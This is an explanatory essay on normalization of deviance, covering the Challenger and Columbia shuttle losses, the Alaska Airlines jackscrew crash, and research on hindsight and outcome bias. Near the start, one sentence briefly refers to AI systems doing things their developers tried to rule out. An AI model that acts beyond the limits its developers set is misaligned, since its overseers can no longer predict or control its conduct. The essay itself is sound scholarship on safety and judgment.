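# Can normalization of deviance be identified before a disaster?

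## What is normalization of deviance, and what would it mean to identify it early?

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to see departures from an earlier or outside standard as acceptable. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, used the idea to explain that accident, and writers on aviation and medicine have since adopted it.

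Both shuttle diagnoses came after the crews had died. Critics think the label can only be applied after a disaster, because an ordinary decision looks like an ignored warning once people know the outcome. Others think an observer can make the diagnosis while the practice is still going on, by comparing it with a standard fixed beforehand. The disagreement matters because a diagnosis that must wait for the disaster cannot help prevent it. AI developers now face the same question when they decide how to respond to systems that do things the developers had tried to rule out.

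### How Vaughan reached the concept

Vaughan came to the concept after mistaking the Challenger launch decision for misconduct. In 1986 she was collecting cases of organizational misconduct to develop a theory that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, that their internal structure gives people the opportunity, and that regulators fail to stop them. She wanted a case from outside profit-seeking companies, and NASA seemed to supply one. Challenger had broken apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because the rubber O-rings that seal the joints of the solid rocket boosters had failed. A presidential commission found that NASA had flown for years with damaged O-rings, and that managers had gone ahead with the launch over the objections of engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters. It accused those managers of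 breaking NASA's own rules. Vaughan later told Columbia Magazine, for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that it had looked to her like the work of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

Vaughan's definition of misconduct required rule violations, so she traced the three most controversial violations in the Commission's account through the original documents. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she then discarded her hypothesis.

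One supposed violation concerned the word "waive". In 1985, after extensive O-ring damage on one mission, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the booster project manager then waived it before each remaining flight leading up to Challenger. The commissioners concluded that the manager had ignored a ban on flying. At NASA, however, a launch constraint triggered an extra review but did not stop flights. A waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place and that engineering analysis supported an exception.

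The phrase "acceptable risk" caused a similar misunderstanding. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, was astonished to find it on the charts for the boosters, and compared NASA's conduct to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other shuttle components, which the Commission had not examined. A NASA procedure written in 1981, before the first flight, required engineers to decide before every launch whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable. The Commission also cited a 1977 memo by a NASA technician, Leon Ray, as calling the booster design unacceptable. Ray actually wrote that making *no change* to the design was unacceptable. He listed possible changes, and later joined the team that made them.

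Vaughan attributed these errors to haste and hindsight. The Commission had three months, and its investigators looked for anything that could explain a bad decision. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify, and none of those in favor.

She started again and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. She concluded that the disaster came from a mistake and that nobody had committed misconduct. Actions that outsiders called deviant after the accident had been normal to the people who took them.

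This establishes compliance with the rules. It also rules out the account in which engineers knew better all along and managers overruled them, because the same Thiokol engineers who objected the night before the launch had recommended flying, launch after launch, in the years before. It does not show that those recommendations were good. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, had a different complaint when he read Vaughan's manuscript, saying "You make us sound like puppets." He thought her explanation left the people involved no power to act. Another limitation is that Vaughan chose Challenger because it had ended badly. In the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), she called the study a retrospective analysis, unlike her later field work among air traffic controllers.

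### The decision cycle

In the booster records Vaughan found one sequence of five steps, repeated flight after flight:

1. Engineers find damage on a returned booster and treat it as a signal of potential danger.
2. The project officially acknowledges the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The project officially accepts the risk.
5. NASA launches the shuttle.

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for wildland firefighters, Vaughan (1997) explained that by "normalized" she meant that engineers first interpreted something as evidence that the design was not performing as predicted, then reinterpreted it as acceptable in official decisions. So "deviance" originally referred to hardware departing from its predicted performance. Graves (2020), a former chief engineer for the shuttle's solid rocket motors, used the term in the same sense in a NASA training session, judging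 hardware by whether it met its design intent.

The cycle could take NASA far from that yardstick because the basis for comparison changed between rounds. The engineers had expected no O-ring damage. When they first found some, they judged it tolerable, reasoning that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. That judgment set a numerical standard, and the next flight's safe return made the standard a precedent. From then on, reviews compared new damage with damage NASA had already accepted instead of with the original expectation of none.

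If, for example, every review tolerated damage 10% worse than the worst so far, ten reviews would raise the limit to about 2.6 times its starting point (1.1^10), even though no single review approved an increase of more than 10%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared NASA's engineering experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to take in ever larger deviations. According to Vaughan, each decision looked routine on its own, and the people making them could see where they were heading only in hindsight.

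Vaughan argues that repeated damage did not alarm anyone sooner because of the order in which the information came. Engineers often made a repair after finding damage, and the several clean flights that followed suggested that it had worked. Some damage had a cause so unusual that they did not expect to see it again. When erosion began to appear on every flight in mid-1985, its regularity reassured them because a new procedure for seating the rings had made erosion more likely, as they had predicted.

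Engineers also worked under schedule pressure. After the Apollo program, NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, and engineers had little standing to interrupt the schedule without numbers to show that the vehicle was unsafe. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own analysis, and they saw little of it. Day-long arguments over thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the organization's layers hid how serious the damage was, even though everyone knew about it. NASA was not generally indifferent to danger, however. Vaughan notes in *System Effects*, a later comparison of the two accidents, that NASA always halted flights to repair faults that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked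 fuel duct to the main engine.

### Two shuttle histories

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three nights of exceptional cold on the launch pad, and engineers afterwards found the worst O-ring damage yet seen. Hot gas had eroded the first ring and reached the second. The engineers suspected the cold but thought such weather unlikely to return, and the temperature tests they needed stayed "on the back burner", as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put it. A year later, with more cold forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger below 53°F but had no test data to support this. Challenger launched at 36°F. In Columbia's case, the problem was insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank during launch. The design specifications prohibited this, yet one section of foam had come loose on about 10 percent of the flights for which pictures existed. In October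 2002 a large piece struck part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's next flight. On that flight foam hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch, and on 1 February 2003 the shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven aboard. The Board found the two histories alike in most respects, but the booster engineers had left a paper trail of growing concern and the Board could find none for the foam, a difference that bears on early diagnosis.

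### What the term does not mean

In Vaughan's original case of normalization of deviance, the engineers and managers followed the rules. But people often use the term for staff who cut corners. *The Normalization of Deviance*, a page on an Emory University site, applies it to operators who depart from rules because they are convinced their own way is better. That is deliberate rule-breaking, even when everyone does it and no one means harm. Vaughan does think her concept helps explain misconduct elsewhere, because people can lose sight of the harm in a practice when all their colleagues accept it.

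Safety research has three other closely related terms. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner drew on public inquiries into disasters to describe an *incubation period*. The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes it as a phase in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards build up unnoticed until an incident exposes them. NASA's engineers, by contrast, noticed the eroded rings, analyzed them and signed off on them.

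The term *practical drift* comes from Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied an accident on 14 April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, he defined it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In practical drift, people gradually stop following a written procedure that stays the same, whereas at NASA the official standard itself changed.

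The widest of the terms is *drift into failure*, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses for slow movement toward an accident through small adaptations, each of which made sense at the time. Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, names five features:

- scarcity and competition
- small steps
- sensitivity to starting conditions
- technology that resists control
- a contribution from the very bodies meant to keep the organization safe, such as boards and regulators

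He treats normalization of deviance as one part of the process and describes it as an apparent insensitivity to evidence that could have shown a "retrospective outsider" how bad the decisions had become. In a 2014 article also called *Drifting into failure*, Dekker and Pruchnicki trace the idea to Turner's incubation period.

The choice of term affects what anyone can diagnose before a disaster. "Incubation" and "drift into failure" both describe a process that ends in disaster, so nobody can be sure it is happening until the disaster occurs. But anyone with the right records can measure a gap between practice and written procedure at any time, or between the damage engineers accept this year and the damage they accepted four years ago. Sociologists disagree about whether such a gap should be called deviance when nothing has gone wrong.

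### Three claims in one diagnosis

"They are normalizing deviance" sounds like a single accusation. It usually contains three, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Suppose a small ferry company cancels crossings when the wind passes 30 knots. One day a captain sails in a 32-knot wind and arrives safely. A month later another sails in 34 knots, reasoning that 32 was fine. After two years the company sails in 40-knot winds and has made sixty crossings above the old limit without an accident.

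The **shift claim** is that a group now accepts what it earlier did not. The ferry company now sails in winds that would once have kept its boats in harbor. Anyone can check this today by comparing the logbook with the old rule, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the ferry later has an accident.

The **warrant claim** is that the evidence available at the time did not justify the shift. The company's sixty safe crossings are weaker evidence than they look. If each crossing had a 1 in 200 chance of capsizing, which is far too high for a ferry, there would still be about a 74 percent chance of sixty safe crossings in a row. If the company has no other evidence, the warrant claim looks strong. But if a naval architect had tested the hull before the company changed the limit and found it stable at 50 knots, the claim would fail. The change would then be sound updating, meaning that the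 company had moved its standard only as far as the evidence warranted.

The **forecast claim** is that the shift will lead to a disaster or, in a weaker form, that it makes one much more likely. If the risk stays at 1 in 200 per windy crossing and the company makes thirty such crossings a year, the chance of a capsize in any one year is about 14 percent, and five years without one are nearly as likely as not. Someone who warned that the danger had greatly increased would therefore be right but could look foolish for years, while a prediction that the ferry was bound to sink by next winter would probably be wrong.

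None of these claims implies another. The ferry with the tested hull might sink in a freak storm, and the decision to raise its limit would still have been sound. An operator who had sailed at 40 knots from the first day of business would not have shifted the limit, yet might be the most likely to lose a boat. The ferry with the untested hull might retire after many years without an accident, but that would not make its owners' decision any better justified.

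An argument against one claim may therefore not affect the others. Pointing out that many companies relax their wind limits and never lose a boat weakens the forecast, but it doesn't change what was recorded in the logbook. A critic might also object that investigators who know the ferry sank will judge those sixty crossings too harshly. That is a reason to distrust a warrant claim made after the sinking, but not the same claim written down and dated while the ferry was still running.

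In Challenger's case, the shift claim is the easiest to support because NASA's signed documents recorded every step, though no one at the time compared the latest acceptance with the first. The warrant claim needs more argument. The engineers had numbers and a backup ring, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged their analysis inadequate because they understood what was happening to the rings but never why. On the forecast, NASA could cite 24 shuttle launches without a loss, but a 1 in 25 risk of loss on every flight would have produced such a record more than a third of the time.

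## How much does knowing the outcome change our judgment of what came before?

Everyone who has assessed NASA's reasoning about the O-rings since January 1986 has known that Challenger broke apart. Psychologists have measured two effects of such knowledge on judgment. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once people know it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the decision-maker had the same information. Both threaten the warrant claim. An investigator with hindsight bias overestimates how strongly the evidence pointed to an accident, and one with outcome bias may condemn the decision even after estimating the risk correctly.

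### Estimating what people could have foreseen

The classic experiments on hindsight bias come from psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings, and the students estimated the probability of each. One group was not told which ending had occurred. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as fact, so three of them were given a false one.

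Every ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version of the war experiment, students who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, compared with 57.2 percent among those who had read that the British won. False reports had the same effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them a 38.4 percent chance of victory, compared with 21.3 percent among those who had read no ending.

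Raising an estimate in this way can be reasonable, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the war. Fischhoff therefore gave another 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than the uninformed students had. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. An accident investigator has a similar task when working out what engineers could have seen at the time.

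FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, but Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025, after a preregistered replication, that the original had low replicability. Fischhoff's groups mostly had about twenty students each, so his averages were imprecise.

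Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a steadier estimate. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely, which it called small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. These figures nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who do not.

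Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated what percentage of people would make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from zero to a maximum of between 7 and 27 percent, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

A modest shift in probability can change a verdict that depends on a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates, using a standard from American negligence law that requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In their scenario, Duluth had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch it in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the standard required an operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent.

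Twenty-five students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood, and 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. Another 26 heard almost identical testimony as jurors after a flood, and 57.7 percent held the city liable for not having hired one. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to more than 50 percentage points. As Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge, a trial also invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not.

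### Judging the decision itself

To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to keep the probabilities fixed. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) did this by telling participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the medical cases in the experiment, success raised the rating of the same decision by 0.70.

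In another of their experiments, participants favored the worse decision because it had turned out well. The 111 participants imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards. Each of them would get $20 if the student drew a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the deck had few red cards, but not after a red one. Yet 13 of the 29 participants who read about a win became more willing to let this student choose for them, compared with 3 of the 29 who read about a loss.

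Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. This gap is far larger than the average hindsight effect in the meta-analyses, though it comes from a single scenario. Even after the failure, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of the scale.

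Professional training does not remove the bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and no reviewer saw both. The proportion of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

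Knowing the outcome can also make agreement among experts less reassuring. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper describes a related study in which pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary, but fairly well when it was permanent. The severe injury may have pushed both reviewers toward the same harsh verdict.

These comparisons don't show how people would have judged without knowing any outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They gave 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners four cases, chosen in advance to range from excellent care to poor, and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. The ending did not affect ratings of the excellent care. The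 table gives the percentage of doctors who judged the care inadequate in the other three cases.

| Case | Quality set in advance | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 12 | 16 | 56 |
| Trauma | Below average | 57 | 69 | 91 |
| Chest pain | Poor | 76 | 92 | 95 |

Learning that the patient had a bad outcome more than tripled the number of doctors who condemned good care. It could add little to the condemnation of poor care, because 92 percent of doctors condemned that without knowing the outcome. More doctors accepted the poor care when they learned that the patient had done well, and the same leniency could affect how people treat near misses.

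### Warnings and instructions

Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group of students the flood trial with added warnings about hindsight. The judge told these jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defense attorney asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred. In this group, 56.0 percent held the city liable, almost the same as the 57.7 percent in the group that knew of the flood but heard no warnings.

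Earlier attempts to reduce the bias, which Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed, had done little better. Urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and telling them about the bias had all failed. "Consider the opposite" instructions, which ask people to think about other possible outcomes, had reduced the bias in some studies but never eliminated it. In those studies, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened or list facts that supported other outcomes, while the jurors in the flood trial only had to think about other outcomes.

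People can believe that outcomes should not count and still be influenced by them. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, the 44 participants who said they should not take the outcome into account still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success.

Expertise may somewhat reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied how badly the patient was harmed. On a five-point scale, average ratings of staff responsibility rose only from 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The severity of harm affected patient-safety experts' judgments less than other participants'. Reading the findings may have kept the effect small, but the study did not test this, because everyone received them.

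The surest remedy is to hide the outcome from the person judging. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn about the harm, but jurors would guess from the fact of a trial that something had gone wrong. Accident inquiries have the same problem. Outside experts could review case files with the outcomes removed, as long as some of the cases had ended well.

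### How a known outcome shapes an accident report

Knowing the outcome affects which facts an investigator thinks matter. Fischhoff asked students to rate the relevance of statements about the Gurkha war on a seven-point scale. Students who believed that the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. The Challenger Commission made a similar choice about relevance when it singled out the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts.

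The investigator then connects the chosen facts, usually by working backward from the accident. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. An investigator tracing Challenger's history backward goes from the failed joint to the cold morning, to the damage after the cold launch of January 1985, to Ray's memo of 1977. The engineers met those events in the opposite order, with clean flights in between.

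An account that traces a single path to the outcome also leaves out the signals that pointed elsewhere. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his work, he credits her with showing how people came to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were buried in noise. If a report quotes ten memos about a faulty seal, the reader also needs to know how many equally worried memos engineers wrote about parts that never failed. Missing ten memos out of twelve would be hard to excuse, but ten out of a thousand might not have stood out.

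Witnesses can add to the distortion without lying. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An engineer who tells an inquiry "I always thought it would fail" may therefore be sincere but wrong. One advantage of Vaughan's method is that it uses documents written before the accident, which do not change in this way. However, she still knew the outcome when she chose which documents to quote.

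### How far to discount a verdict reached after an accident

If a bad outcome can add harsh verdicts but never remove them, the Dutch figures imply that roughly 29 percent of the harsh verdicts on the good care (16 of every 56) would have occurred even if the doctors had not known the outcome. The figure is 76 percent for the below-average care and 97 percent for the poor care. No single discount for hindsight therefore fits every case. Hindsight does the most damage to people who made a defensible decision and makes little difference to those whose conduct was plainly bad from the start.

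Applying these results to normalization of deviance requires some extrapolation. The participants judged single decisions in an hour or less, whereas someone investigating an organization may spend years studying a long series of decisions. Investigators could use the additional records to correct a first impression, or to support an explanation they had already chosen. The shift claim is also less exposed to hindsight bias than the warrant claim, because it doesn't require estimating what people should have foreseen.

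An accident can also be fair evidence of bad decisions. Suppose that one ferry company in ten is careless, and that the chance of losing a boat in a given year is 1 in 100 for a careless company and 1 in 1,000 for a careful one. An outsider who knows only that a company lost a boat this year should raise the probability that it is careless from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Baron and Hershey make the same point, using space-shuttle accidents as an example. They say that someone with no other information can reasonably start from the hypothesis that the decisions were bad. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for not systematically considering when an outcome is useful evidence of this kind. The outcome becomes less useful as the investigator learns what the decision-makers knew. Once the investigator has all their information, the accident adds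 nothing about whether that information justified the decision.

The experiments also do not show that people judge well before the outcome. Nobody knows the true chance of a flood in the Duluth story, so we can't tell whether the planners or the jurors were closer to it. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the chance of anything that has not happened yet, which they call a "foresight bias". The predictions about Nixon's trips fit this, since too many of the events that people had called extremely unlikely or impossible happened.

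## Does deviance exist only after the outcome?

Hindsight bias can only distort a judgment that has a right answer. NASA's evidence in January 1986 either justified a launch or did not, and people who know about the disaster may misjudge which. A more radical objection to the idea of normalization of deviance is that there is no right answer before an accident, because a practice becomes deviant only when an accident leads people to call it deviant. On this view, nobody can identify deviance beforehand because it does not exist yet.

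The objection usually appears in pieces, scattered through the literature on accidents. Put together, the pieces form this argument:

1. A practice is deviant only relative to a standard.
2. Before the accident, the insiders' standard counts the practice as normal.
3. People choose the standard that condemns the practice afterwards, because of the accident.
4. Therefore nobody can identify the deviance beforehand.

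Someone who accepts this argument can still say that NASA normalized deviance before Challenger, but cannot say it about any organization that has not yet had an accident.

### The Alaska Airlines jackscrew

A good test of the argument is a case in which people wrote down their standards long before anything went wrong. Dekker describes one in *Why we need new accident models*. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California after a mechanism in its tail failed. On this type of aircraft, a motor turns a vertical screw, called the jackscrew, which moves a nut up or down to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. The thread carries a load of about 5,000 pounds and wears away without enough grease. If it wears out, the pilots can no longer control whether the nose points up or down.

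Douglas launched the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, in the mid-1960s and recommended greasing its jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. The table shows how the interval grew.

| Year | Arrangement | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Douglas's recommendation | 300–350 |
| 1985 | Every second "B check", with checks 350 hours apart | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks now 500 hours apart | 1,000 |
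| 1988 | B checks abolished; every eighth "A check", 125 hours apart | 1,000 |
| 1991 | A checks now 150 hours apart | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks now 200 hours apart | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Separate task card: every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

After 1985, no single change lengthened the jackscrew's greasing interval by more than about 60 percent, but by 1996 the interval was more than seven times the upper end of Douglas's range. In 1987, 1991 and 1994, the interval between whole maintenance checks grew, and the greasing interval grew with it, without anyone having to make a decision about the jackscrew.

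Inspections of the thread became rarer too. After a year of DC-9 flights, Douglas learned that threads were wearing much faster than it had predicted. It advised airlines to check how much thread had worn away by measuring the play between the screw and the nut about every 3,600 hours. Alaska measured it every 5,000 hours in 1985, but only about every 9,550 in 1996. In 1997 mechanics measured the aircraft that later crashed and found the play at the permitted limit of 0.040 inch. The rules did not make clear what to do next, and the maintenance base had no replacement parts in stock. Six days later, after a second measurement showed less play, the aircraft went back into service. Dekker stresses that the airline broke no rules by extending the inspection interval, and that the regulator agreed to the changes.

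### Standards that existed before the accident

Deviance can depend on a standard that existed long before the accident. Similarly, a train is late only relative to a timetable, yet passengers know it is late before it arrives. A critic who argues that deviance exists only after the outcome because it is relative to a standard needs another reason to think that the relevant standard appears only afterwards.

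Dekker quotes a passage from *Unruly Technology*, a 1988 article by the British sociologist of science Brian Wynne, that contrasts the public belief that accidents come from breaking clear rules with the way experts work. Wynne argues that experts make judgments in ambiguous situations and that "rules follow evolving practices". If he is right, a gap between the rulebook and the work is ordinary. Investigators will find one after almost any accident, and they could have found others where nothing went wrong, so a gap alone is weak evidence of danger.

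An observer can still measure the drift. If a railway reissued its timetable every month to match the previous month's arrivals, its trains would hardly ever be late, but anyone who had kept the old timetables could show that the service had slowed down. Alaska's schedule changed similarly. An inspector who checked only whether mechanics were following the current schedule would have missed the drift, but could have found it by comparing the schedules of 1985 and 1996.

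Dekker replies that rules and standards are constantly renegotiated as new data come in, and that any standard that stays fixed soon proves useless or out of date. Douglas's first recommendation may well have become outdated, because Douglas made it before airlines had much experience with the aircraft. But an outdated standard can be too lax as well as too strict. The early reports of rapid wear were a reason to watch the jackscrew more closely, yet over the next three decades the airline greased and measured it less often. Even if the old standard was wrong, the airline needed evidence to justify moving so far from it.

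Dekker's account suggests that an important part of that evidence was missing. Technicians did not have to record or track the play they measured, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in the figures. Without records, nobody could see how fast the threads were wearing as the intervals grew. The committees that set the intervals may have had other reasons for thinking them safe. Even so, a reviewer in 1996, four years before the crash, could have asked for the wear records and learned there were none.

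### What counted as normal to insiders

Good evidence supports the claim that insiders saw the practice as normal. Vaughan found that NASA's decisions to keep launching made sense to the managers and engineers who made them, and Dekker found the same at Alaska Airlines. Mechanics there greased the jackscrew at night, sometimes in the rain, from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through access panels barely wide enough for one hand. The work was always like that, so they did not report these conditions.

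However, the insiders' standard changes over time. Dekker himself observes that before 1985, failing to measure the play after 2,500 hours could have counted as a reportable incident. By 1996, the schedule allowed nearly four times as long. Insiders in 1984 would have rejected the interval accepted in 1996, so the premise is true only of the latest standard, which had drifted.

Alaska did not fully meet even that. When investigators recovered the jackscrew from the ocean floor, they found no evidence that anyone had greased it adequately at the previous interval, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The airline also measured the play with a single tool made in its own workshops, which Dekker describes as nowhere near the manufacturer's specifications. Investigators could fault both practices by standards that already existed, and a supervisor could have checked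 the tool against the specifications on any working day.

Insiders can also disagree with one another. By 1985 Morton Thiokol had a task force working full time on hot gas leaking past the O-rings. Six months before Challenger's last flight, task force member Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the company did not fix the problem (Michigan Public, 2026). The official judgment that the risk was acceptable decided whether the shuttle flew, but it was not the only judgment inside the organization.

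One memo is weak evidence without a count of equally worried memos about parts that never failed. That is a reason not to rely on his warning, but it doesn't support the critic's claim that no insider saw anything abnormal. That claim is false for Challenger and may be closer to the truth for Columbia, since the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no comparable trail of growing concern about the foam.

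### What an accident adds

An accident gives people a reason to examine the files, but the standard they apply may already have existed. Douglas, for example, had recommended its interval more than thirty years before the aircraft crashed.

The standard need not be a number. Dekker quotes the Columbia Board's report that the shuttle's mission managers later admitted the analysis used to justify further flights had been "lousy". He asks how they could have found it normal at the time, and answers that schedule and budget pressure had shaped what seemed reasonable to them. That is plausible, but ideas about what makes an engineering analysis adequate existed before 2003, and a reviewer could have applied them to the foam before the launch. In both cases, the critic concludes that nobody could have applied the standard in time from the fact that nobody did.

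For some accidents that stronger claim is correct. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's theory, gives four reasons why warnings fail to prevent disasters:

- Nobody has the information.
- People notice it but do not appreciate what it means.
- Different people hold parts of it and nobody puts them together.
- People do not pass bad news up to senior managers.

Foresight is impossible only when nobody has the information. If a metal cracks through a process that no scientist has discovered, nobody can write a rule to inspect for it until something breaks. But that isn't normalization of deviance either, because people had no departure from a standard to notice and accept. In the other three situations, someone has all or part of the information. Alaska's wear measurements, for example, were available, but nobody put them together.

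Mike Lauder, who has written a book for executives based on Turner's theory, is skeptical of the many official inquiries that blame managers for a failure of foresight, as if a little more thought would have prevented the crisis. He asks whether anyone without hindsight could have identified the factors that actually led to the failure. That is harder than noticing that a standard has moved. A reviewer at Alaska Airlines in 1996 could have listed every maintenance task whose interval had doubled. The jackscrew would have been on the list, probably among many other parts that never caused an accident. The reviewer could have kept only the parts that had no independent backup and whose failure would bring down the aircraft, but this shorter list would still have given places to look rather than a prediction.

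Lauder reworks Turner's theory into a set of tools for executives who want to catch the warning signs of their next crisis, so he does not treat foresight as hopeless. But his fully worked example is a past case, which illustrates the tools but cannot show that they work when the outcome is unknown.

### Is there no fact, or one that people miss?

Critics who say that deviance is visible only in hindsight can mean different things. They may mean that there is no fact about whether a practice is deviant until the outcome is known. They may mean that there is a fact beforehand, but insiders cannot see it from their position. Or they may mean only that people can see it beforehand but usually misjudge it. Dekker's writings support more than one of these readings.

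Dekker's most radical passages come from *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011), an article he wrote with two scholars at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. It starts from the idea that nobody in a complex organization can know the whole of it. Every description leaves most of it out, and people in different positions leave out different things. When investigators pick the "events" that led to an accident, they are therefore constructing a story rather than uncovering one. Dekker and his co-authors say there is no objective way to make this selection and no procedure for deciding which account is correct.

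If all of this is true, it applies to accounts written after an accident as much as to those written before. A crash does not give anyone a complete view of the organization, and according to the article it makes matters worse, because the organization has changed by the time investigators arrive. The conclusion would have to be that there is never a fact about deviance, even after an accident. Dekker and his co-authors also say that the quality of a decision cannot be judged by its consequences. If they are right, a crash cannot turn a sound decision into a deviant one.

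Dekker and colleagues do not fully accept the radical view. They deny that every description is as good as any other, and they accept that decision-makers can assess the probabilities of particular outcomes but cannot be certain of them. A warrant claim requires only an assessment of probabilities. Someone who says in 1996 that Alaska Airlines has no good evidence for its greasing interval is making a statement about probabilities and the evidence for them, and does not have to know that an aircraft will crash in 2000.

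Their more cautious conclusion is that it would be unfair to single out for punishment a decision like NASA's gradual reclassification of foam strikes from a safety problem to a maintenance problem. It was one decision among tens of thousands, and they argue that its link to the accident was "probably impossible to foresee". A reader can accept this and still think that an observer could have noticed the reclassification and asked what justified it, since whether a standard has slipped is a separate question from whether a manager deserves prosecution.

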